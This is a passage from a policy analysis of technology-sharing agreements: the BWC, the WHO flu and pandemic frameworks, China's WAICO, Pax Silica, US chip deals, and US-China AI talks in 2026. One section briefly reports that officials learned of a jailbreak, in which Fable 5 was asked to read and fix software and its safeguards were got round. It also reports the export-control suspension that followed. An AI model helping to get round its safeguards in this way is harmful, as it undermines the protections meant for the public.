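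The dispute over export controls took up years of negotiation and gave the United States one more reason to reject the protocol, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Dropping Article X from the talks would not have answered the American objection to visits, and developing countries might have stopped supporting the protocol.

### Another attempt at cooperation and verification

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group on seven topics, including verification and cooperation under Article X. The group's draft report would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for cooperation, with a steering group and a trust fund. Delegates have rearranged the text so that the decisions on the two mechanisms mirror each other. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie sees this as a sign of how closely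 governments connect the two. The draft would only start further discussions on verification.

The promise of money has weakened during the negotiations. In August 2026, India recalled that members were originally going to have to contribute to the trust fund, but that negotiators had made contributions voluntary to get agreement. The United States also objected to letting the fund accept money from donors outside the convention, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not pay.

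Export controls are still the hardest subject. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes them as "deeply contested" at the August session. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals, while exporting countries want the final say. India, once a critic of the Australia Group, joined it in 2018 and is now working with Norway on wording that both sides can accept. Delegates did agree on one paragraph about restrictions, after redrafting it to recall what earlier conferences had accepted.

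By the end of August the group had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the report. But it works by consensus, so any member can block the whole text, and Iran and Russia have raised objections. The last five-day session opened on 7 December 2026. In a message to delegates that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted that the convention still had no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

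Guthrie has heard a few delegates wonder whether to move the work to a different forum. He thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and contains nothing like Article X. Negotiators would no longer have to balance safety measures against cooperation. Developing countries might well see this as a safety-only regime that takes away a promise they have been trying to get fulfilled for 50 years.

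### Indonesia withholds its flu viruses

For decades, countries sent flu virus samples to a WHO network free of charge. The network's laboratories analysed them and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. A country that supplied a virus had no claim on any vaccine made from it.

Around the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than anywhere else. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that Indonesia gave away its viruses and would then have to buy vaccines it could not afford. In a pandemic there might have been none to buy, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's supply.

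Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples put other countries at risk, including poor ones. Without recent samples, it was harder for scientists to tell whether the virus had begun to spread between people and to keep vaccines up to date. Other countries could also supply H5N1 samples, but companies needed Indonesia's strain to make a vaccine that closely matched it, which gave Indonesia some bargaining power.

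The 2009 swine flu pandemic supported Indonesia's complaint. WHO had to ask governments and companies for donations, and the first donated vaccines reached poorer countries in January 2010, months after rich countries had begun vaccinating. WHO eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but by then the worst of the pandemic was over.

### Contracts for samples

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Its force comes from standard contracts that bind anyone who receives potentially pandemic flu viruses from the network. The framework itself is not a treaty and does not bind governments.

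A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six options. The first two are to donate vaccine to WHO or to reserve it for WHO at an affordable price. The standard amount for either is at least 10% of the vaccine the company makes during a pandemic, although WHO can negotiate between 5% and 20%. The next two are to donate or reserve antiviral drugs in the same way, but the amount is a fixed number of treatments instead of a percentage. The last two are to license the company's technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either on fair terms or free of royalties.

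GSK, for example, agreed to donate 7.5% of its pandemic flu vaccine to WHO and reserve another 2.5% for WHO to buy. If GSK made 40 million doses in a month, WHO would receive 3 million free and could buy 1 million more. WHO would get its share as the doses left the factory, rather than after GSK had supplied everyone else. Together, WHO's contracts cover roughly a tenth of expected world production, or several hundred million doses.

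Companies that use the network also pay WHO an annual contribution. The total was set at $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Most of it pays for laboratories, disease monitoring and other preparations in countries that need help, and WHO keeps the rest for use in a pandemic.

Most vaccine makers have promised doses instead of licences. A country that wants its own vaccine industry gets little from such a contract, although it may get a vaccine much sooner.

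The contracts also have a gap. They apply to companies that receive physical material from the network, but a company can now make some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which it may be able to download without signing anything.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The flu contracts did not apply to COVID-19. Developing countries shared samples of the virus quickly but were the last to get vaccines and treatments. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to prevent a repeat.

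In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests it produced. It would donate at least half of this, or 10% of production, and reserve the rest for WHO at "affordable prices", or at cost, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026).

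Governments left the terms of participation to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and they cannot ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. The agreement puts rapid sharing of samples and fair sharing of benefits "on an equal footing", and the annex has to specify who must do what, and when, to apply that principle.

The Africa Group wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and genetic data. As Cullinan explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026), a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the country or region and sign a contract with WHO before getting access. Its main ally is the Group for Equity, 33 mostly developing countries including Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. Both groups also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their pandemic products to other manufacturers.

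The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and keep some databases open. It warns that applying the full contract from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage researchers to get their pathogens elsewhere.

The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the developing countries' "transactional approach" "very unsuited to get to good results". Indonesia replied a week later that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to", as Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026).

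The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Cullinan describes the EU as opposed to standard contracts, but *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that both models include legally binding contracts. The sides disagree about when a user has to take on obligations, and about whether the annex should contain complete contracts, which more than 80 states drafted in December 2025, or only minimum terms on which WHO would negotiate with each company.

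Countries also disagree about outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some developed countries want pathogen samples from these outbreaks but do not want to promise vaccines at that stage. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that without early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share samples and sequences. Early access matters most for safety, because an outbreak is easiest to contain before it becomes a pandemic.

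James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International doubts that access to pathogens gives developing countries reliable bargaining power. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he argues that companies can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that nobody may be able to trace which genetic sequence was used in which product. He proposes that governments instead demand benefits when a company applies for approval to sell a vaccine or drug, since every company needs that approval wherever it got the pathogen.

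Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries in the September and November talks, rejected the idea that companies can simply find sequences elsewhere. It argued that a sequence can be available somewhere without companies having lawful and timely access to it, and that countries share faster when they can see what they will get back. Love's plan is also weak because it relies on the governments with the largest markets, which have the most power over drug companies, to impose the condition for the benefit of other countries.

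In May 2026 WHO's members extended the talks by a year, with instructions that now cover the contracts. In September the global health researcher Suerie Moon described the agreement as in "continued limbo" in NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). The ninth round ended on 13 November without a finished annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Even with an annex, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to come into force. The United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025.

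### Do stated quantities work better?

| Agreement | What suppliers promise | How specific the promise is | What they had delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Exchange of technology for peaceful uses | No amounts, dates or named suppliers | Voluntary aid and ordinary trade; no dedicated mechanism |
| Influenza framework | Vaccines, drugs or licences, and money | Quantities in contracts with each company | Yearly payments; vaccines fall due only in a flu pandemic |
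| Pandemic Agreement | A share of vaccines, treatments and tests | A 20% target, but no agreed contracts | Nothing yet, as it is not in force |

The flu contribution is the best evidence for making promises exact. It has a total, a yearly deadline and a list of companies that owe it, so WHO can tell who has not paid. A promise of "the fullest possible exchange" is too vague for anyone to tell which countries have broken it. There is much less evidence on vaccines, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011.

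Even an exact contract can fail if a government blocks exports, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. COVAX, an international scheme for buying and distributing vaccines, had ordered hundreds of millions of doses from the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose sharply in India, the government held back exports, and COVAX received no more doses from the institute until November. COVAX delivered fewer than half of the 2 billion doses it had aimed to deliver by the end of the year. A flu contract with a vaccine company could fail in the same way if the company's government kept the doses.

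The flu framework also covers much less than the convention's Article X, which applies to a whole science. The framework is limited to one kind of virus and a small number of companies, and a dose of vaccine does not help anyone build a weapon. Even if a treaty promised each member ten fermenters a year, exporters would still worry about what a particular buyer meant to do with them.

Exact promises are also harder to agree on. Governments accepted the principle of equal footing in 2025 and have been arguing about the contracts since. Article X was easier to accept because it committed suppliers to little. Such a vague promise may be enough for a treaty most states want to join anyway, but a state deciding whether to give up something valuable will not count on a benefit that nobody has measured.

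An AI agreement could follow the flu contracts by naming a supplier, a monthly amount of computing time and the safety breaches that would suspend delivery. The supplier's government would also need to sign, because its export controls could otherwise override the contract. Naming a body to decide whether a refusal is justified would also help, since the Biological Weapons Convention has never had one. But Indonesia got governments to negotiate by withholding viruses they needed. A country without a frontier AI developer has less to withhold, so suppliers may offer it something closer to Article X.

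## What are states offering each other now, and on what terms?

By late 2026 both China and the United States were offering AI technology to other countries, but neither had made its main offers conditional on AI safety rules. China asked for very little in return, while the United States asked mainly for investment, secure supply chains and help keeping its technology away from China.

Promising to keep technology secure is different from promising to use it safely. A country could import 10,000 AI chips, prevent any from being stolen or resold, and still use them to train a dangerous model without testing it. A safety promise would require the country to test the model, report accidents or stay below an agreed limit.

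| Arrangement | What suppliers offer | What recipients promise | Do recipients promise anything about AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | Training, technical cooperation and help in finding suppliers | Yearly contributions | Shared aims, but no specific duty |
| Pax Silica, led by the United States | An effort to give partners access to AI technology | Cooperation on supply chains and protecting technology | No |
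| American AI Export Program | Packages of chips, models and services | Payment and respect for export controls | No |
| American chip deals with Gulf states | Advanced AI chips | Investment, reporting and controls on resale | No |
| Project Glasswing, run by Anthropic | Hosted access to Claude Mythos 5 | Use for securing software | Only the organisations that take part, not their governments |
| Open-weight models | Weights that anyone can download | At most, the terms of a licence | No |

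### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standards project in China. In November, China became the first member to approve the agreement, by which time there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

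Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the text. Article 2 sets out four purposes: making AI available to all, creating an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrowing the gap in access between countries, and addressing its risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation will run a platform that matches members that need technology with members that can supply it, help with training, coordinate technical standards and encourage joint work on open-source AI.

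Any state can apply, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership. The only specific duty Magliveras describes is to pay a yearly contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. A member can leave with a year's notice. Safety is one of the agreement's purposes, but a government would not have to test a model or report an accident to stay in good standing. China and the other suppliers do not have to give members any set amount of technology either, so both sides' commitments are about as vague as Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention.

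The organisation's council could add firmer rules later. It decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 will make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that a tiny group could then make the first decisions. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the standards themselves or end up adopting China's.

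President Xi Jinping made more concrete offers at the conference that followed the signing. According to Caixin Global, China will provide developing countries with a total of 5,000 AI training places over five years. It will also set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and install an AI system that warns of dangerous weather in 30 countries.

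Xi promised to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" through better laws and standards in China, but Caixin reports no matching demand on the countries receiving help, so the offers are aid rather than a bargain. They are also fairly safe to make, since something like a storm warning can't be used to do much harm. The reported list includes no chips or computing time, which would be worth more to a state with its own AI ambitions. China may still get something in return, such as customers for its companies and support for its standards.

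### American exports and Pax Silica

The United States began 2025 with a more restrictive policy. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI compute. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, all in the second tier, objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The Trump administration withdrew the framework and set out to sell more American AI abroad.

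In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Export Program. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data-centre equipment with models, security measures and applications. The government helps the companies find buyers and financing. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said in a speech published by the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should become "the global default".

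Buyers have to comply with American export controls, but the programme does not require their governments to regulate frontier models. It also offers foreign industry less than some partners hoped. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the groups that supply the packages. In February 2026 a White House official announced an initiative to include companies from partner countries, but the Commerce Department's guidance in March did not mention it.

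Helberg also leads Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration in December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, comes close to promising to share technology. Signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of advances behind the AI economy. They also agree that cooperating to protect sensitive technology is important. They call "trustworthy systems" essential but accept no tests or limits.

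Countries join mainly because of what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the UAE have energy and money. At least three members have committed funds through their sovereign wealth funds. Chips for Peace, by contrast, would have sent the most help to poorer countries, which have the least to offer such a coalition.

Members may also be expected to keep their distance from China, but the texts differ on how far. In the version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, signatories say they want to deploy "only" trusted networks, free from control by countries of concern. The Australian text has neither restriction. A government that already relies on Chinese telecoms equipment could sign the Australian version much more easily.

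Ten new partners joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The United States and 34 others also signed a statement on regulation, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (full text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment", plan to expand access to compute, and will explore ways to export AI together.

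This is the closest Pax Silica comes to asking members for a promise about how they govern AI, and it favours lighter rules. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Members can still adopt safety rules. Five of them, including Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the Paris Declaration a few months later.

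The United States has announced modest funding for the coalition. Tanner and colleagues describe a call for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to speed up shipments of chips and minerals and record where they came from. A trial will begin in Panama's ports. Its purpose is commercial, but inspectors would also need a reliable record of chip shipments under most of the proposed safety agreements.

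### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The Financial Times reported it that month as an accord between nine governments on protecting AI technology from risks involving China, and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated that number. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times story, omits Singapore. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, includes it.

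The signatories agreed on a definition of sensitive technology that includes software, components and know-how whose improper transfer could create military, economic or intelligence risks. They also plan five working groups on subjects such as supply-chain security and the use of AI in important industries. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

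Better protection could make AI somewhat safer, because thieves who can't copy a frontier model's weights can't remove its safeguards either. But the declaration does not restrict what its signatories build. China sees it as an attempt at exclusion. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, called the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

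### Chips for the Gulf

The American deals with Gulf states have the most detailed conditions. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a partnership that included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to invest in American data centres, bring its national-security rules closer to those of the United States and prevent the diversion of American technology. That November, the Commerce Department allowed two AI companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

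G42 offered further checks in February 2026. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* describes a system that would let the United States continuously verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, using cryptographic records instead of occasional audits. G42 suggested that other Pax Silica members could copy the system.

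This arrangement has much of what a technology-sharing agreement on safety would need. The recipient badly wants the chips, the supplier can refuse to send more, and both accept monitoring. It lacks a safety duty. If a chip licence allowed large training runs only after safety tests, a system that tracks authorised use might also help enforce that rule. The United States would first have to satisfy itself that G42 could not falsify the records.

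The United States has also used chips to reward political support. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that it relaxed its controls on chip sales to the UAE after Emirati help in the Iran conflict. A supplier that does this will find it harder to use the same chips to enforce safety rules. If the UAE broke a rule on model testing while the United States needed its help in a war, Washington would have a strong reason to keep selling it chips. The United States made a similar choice when it waived nuclear sanctions on Pakistan.

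### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and officials would use a classified process to decide which models it covered. The same day, Anthropic announced wider access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use it to find and fix software flaws. A week later the company released Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

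On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably tell its customers' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone.

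The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

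G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegates discussed an exemption with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It would let a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, regain access to American frontier models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources for this but gives no criteria for becoming a partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says the leaders' meeting with AI companies produced nothing conclusive.

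According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal, asking the leaders to form an American-led coalition that would set binding safety rules, arrange access to advanced models and keep chips from adversaries. If access depended on following the rules, this would be a technology-sharing agreement much like Chips for Peace.

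On 25 June, with the suspension still in force, the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the initiative will improve coordination among "trusted allies and partners". The declaration lists frontier models among the technologies for cooperation, so the EU joined a coalition that offered to share them while its own citizens could not use two of the best models.

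The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Mythos 5 returned first, for approved American government bodies and members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5 returned the next day, after Anthropic had added software to block attempts to get around its safeguards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that Glasswing would continue with its plan to admit 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

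Accounts differ on whether the EU secured access to Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund says the EU had negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency in early June. But Reuters reported two weeks later that the EU was still seeking access, and in early July a Commission spokesman told Axios that the Commission hoped to get it through Glasswing. If there was an agreement, it had evidently not been carried out by then.

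The American government had a reasonable argument for moving quickly. Helberg said it wanted to stop attackers from using new models against friendly countries. If a model's safeguards fail, somebody needs to be able to stop its use within hours, which aviation penalties cannot do. However, Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same result as the jailbreak, so suspending two of them did little to protect other countries.

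The suspension was badly designed for enforcing an agreement. No foreign government had broken a promise, and none could regain access by changing its conduct, because restoration depended on talks between Anthropic and Washington.

### What allies learned from it

RUSI concludes that allied users can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers may now need to check the nationality of a model's users.

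European governments were already trying to depend less on American technology, and the suspension gave them another reason. The European Commission has proposed a technological sovereignty package that includes European-made AI tools. In the United Kingdom, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence. The German Marshall Fund thinks full independence is unachievable and expects European systems to handle more national-security data while businesses continue to use American ones.

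Under that division, the United States could still bargain by threatening to cut European companies off from a useful AI service, but it would have less influence over the government systems that matter most in a crisis. The more often a supplier uses its power to cut others off, the more they will spend to end their dependence on it.

American allies also have technology they could withhold. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Germany, Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the chip industry. The German Marshall Fund argues that no American export controls on frontier AI can work without these allies' active help. In theory, the allies could demand reliable access to models in return. So far most have preferred to join Pax Silica and keep other options open. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments intend to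 use American technology where possible and find ways to do without it elsewhere.

### How a free offer weakens a conditional one

Competition limits the safety rules a country will accept. Suppose hosted access to an American model is worth 10 units a year to a country, and a free Chinese model that it can run on its own computers is worth 7. The American model adds only 3 units, so the country will refuse any safety rules that would reduce that model's value to it by more than 3. Without the Chinese model, it would have accepted rules that reduced the value by up to 10.

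The risk of another suspension further limits the safety rules the country will accept. If it expects to lose the American model one year in five and use the Chinese one instead, access to the American model is worth 9.4 units on average, and the country will now accept safety rules that burden it by at most 2.4 units. The American supplier can respond by asking for less or by offering something the country cannot get for free.

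China's free models are good enough to be useful to other countries. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. According to RUSI, Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, has built part of its national AI programme on Qwen. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

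Open-weight models appeal to recipients because no supplier can switch them off, but this also means that a supplier can't enforce an agreement by threatening to withdraw them. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may also let developers copy abilities from a service that its supplier controls into a model that nobody can withdraw. American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Fable 5, and Moonshot has released Kimi K3 openly.

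A country still needs chips to run a free model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, a single copy would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These would cost roughly $560,000 at 2025 prices. Most governments could afford enough chips to serve a few officials, but serving millions of people would take far more hardware. A chip supplier therefore keeps some influence over a country that uses free models, as long as the country cannot buy suitable chips elsewhere.

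Suppliers could also agree on common conditions, as nuclear suppliers did after 1975. This would be difficult with AI, because China and the United States would both have to take part and neither could recall the models its companies had already published. At present, whichever country imposed conditions first would risk losing customers to the other.

Kazakhstan has accepted both offers. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of China's organisation three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then offered to host the organisation's Central Asian office. Neither supplier has made Kazakhstan choose between them, and if one attached burdensome safety rules to its offer, Kazakhstan might turn towards the other.

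### What recipient states want

Governments that import AI mostly ask for more of it. Caixin Global reported that at the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. He also wanted AI to bring countries together instead of dividing them geopolitically. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, was more concerned with misuse and asked for AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking.

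Some partners accept restrictions but want to help write them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should be included so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The European Commission's spokesman said that EU law was "not up for negotiation". The EU would therefore probably reject an offer of models in exchange for weaker AI rules, but it might accept one conditional on the kind of testing its law already requires.

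Both great powers present themselves as protection against coercion by the other. When India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). He has also criticised the idea of "digital sovereignty" in the UN's Global Digital Compact because he thinks it would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments (Brussels Report, 2026). Duplication is wasteful if suppliers are reliable, but after June it looked more like insurance against unreliable ones.

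Membership can be unpopular at home for other reasons. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields. A government may value a new hub highly even when nearby residents see mainly its drawbacks.

International meetings in 2026 supported wider access without obliging anyone to provide it. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, 86 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration that gave more attention to digital infrastructure and inclusion. Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the United States signed because the text was voluntary, and that it had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier because it feared binding rules. More than $250 billion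 in infrastructure investment was also announced at the summit. If the investors follow through, this could do more for access than the declaration, but the plans are commercial and do not depend on safety commitments.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July and invited all 193 member states. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. A scientific panel told the meeting that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15%.

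These priorities suggest that access would be an effective reward, since most governments say they want it, and that few governments will offer safety commitments unless asked. In Geneva the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, and in Shanghai he said the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. He also asked for common standards on testing and liability, but did not make access depend on them.

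Guaranteed access would protect poorer countries from another sudden suspension, but it would also remove the penalty that makes a technology-sharing agreement enforceable. One compromise would be to guarantee every country a basic level of service and attach safety conditions only to the most capable models and the largest supplies of chips. Disputes over frontier research would then not interrupt a farmer's translation service, and suppliers could still withhold the advanced models and chips from a government that broke the rules.

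## Could the United States and China make such a bargain?

The United States and China discussed AI risks at three summits in 2026, but neither offered the other technology in return for restraint. By early December they had agreed to hold further talks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Chips and access to models stayed off the agenda. A deal to trade technology for restraint would have to overcome rivalry, military fears, weak verification, domestic politics and the interests of the companies that own the technology.

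### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

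Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

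The first discussion was part of the trade talks. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda.

Two days earlier, CNN had reported that an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst saw that the claim was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the talks.

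Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are otherwise almost the same.

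Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither government explained what counts as an incident. According to Huxiu, the two governments disagreed over who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report. If each government decides for itself, it can keep quiet about its own accidents while demanding explanations for the other's.

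Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

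The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase that commits neither country to anything specific.

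The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean approving every strike or only setting general rules, and neither country could easily check what the other's officers do.

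These agreements amount to a small safety-only regime. They may prevent a misunderstanding, but they do not limit what either country builds.

### What each country withholds

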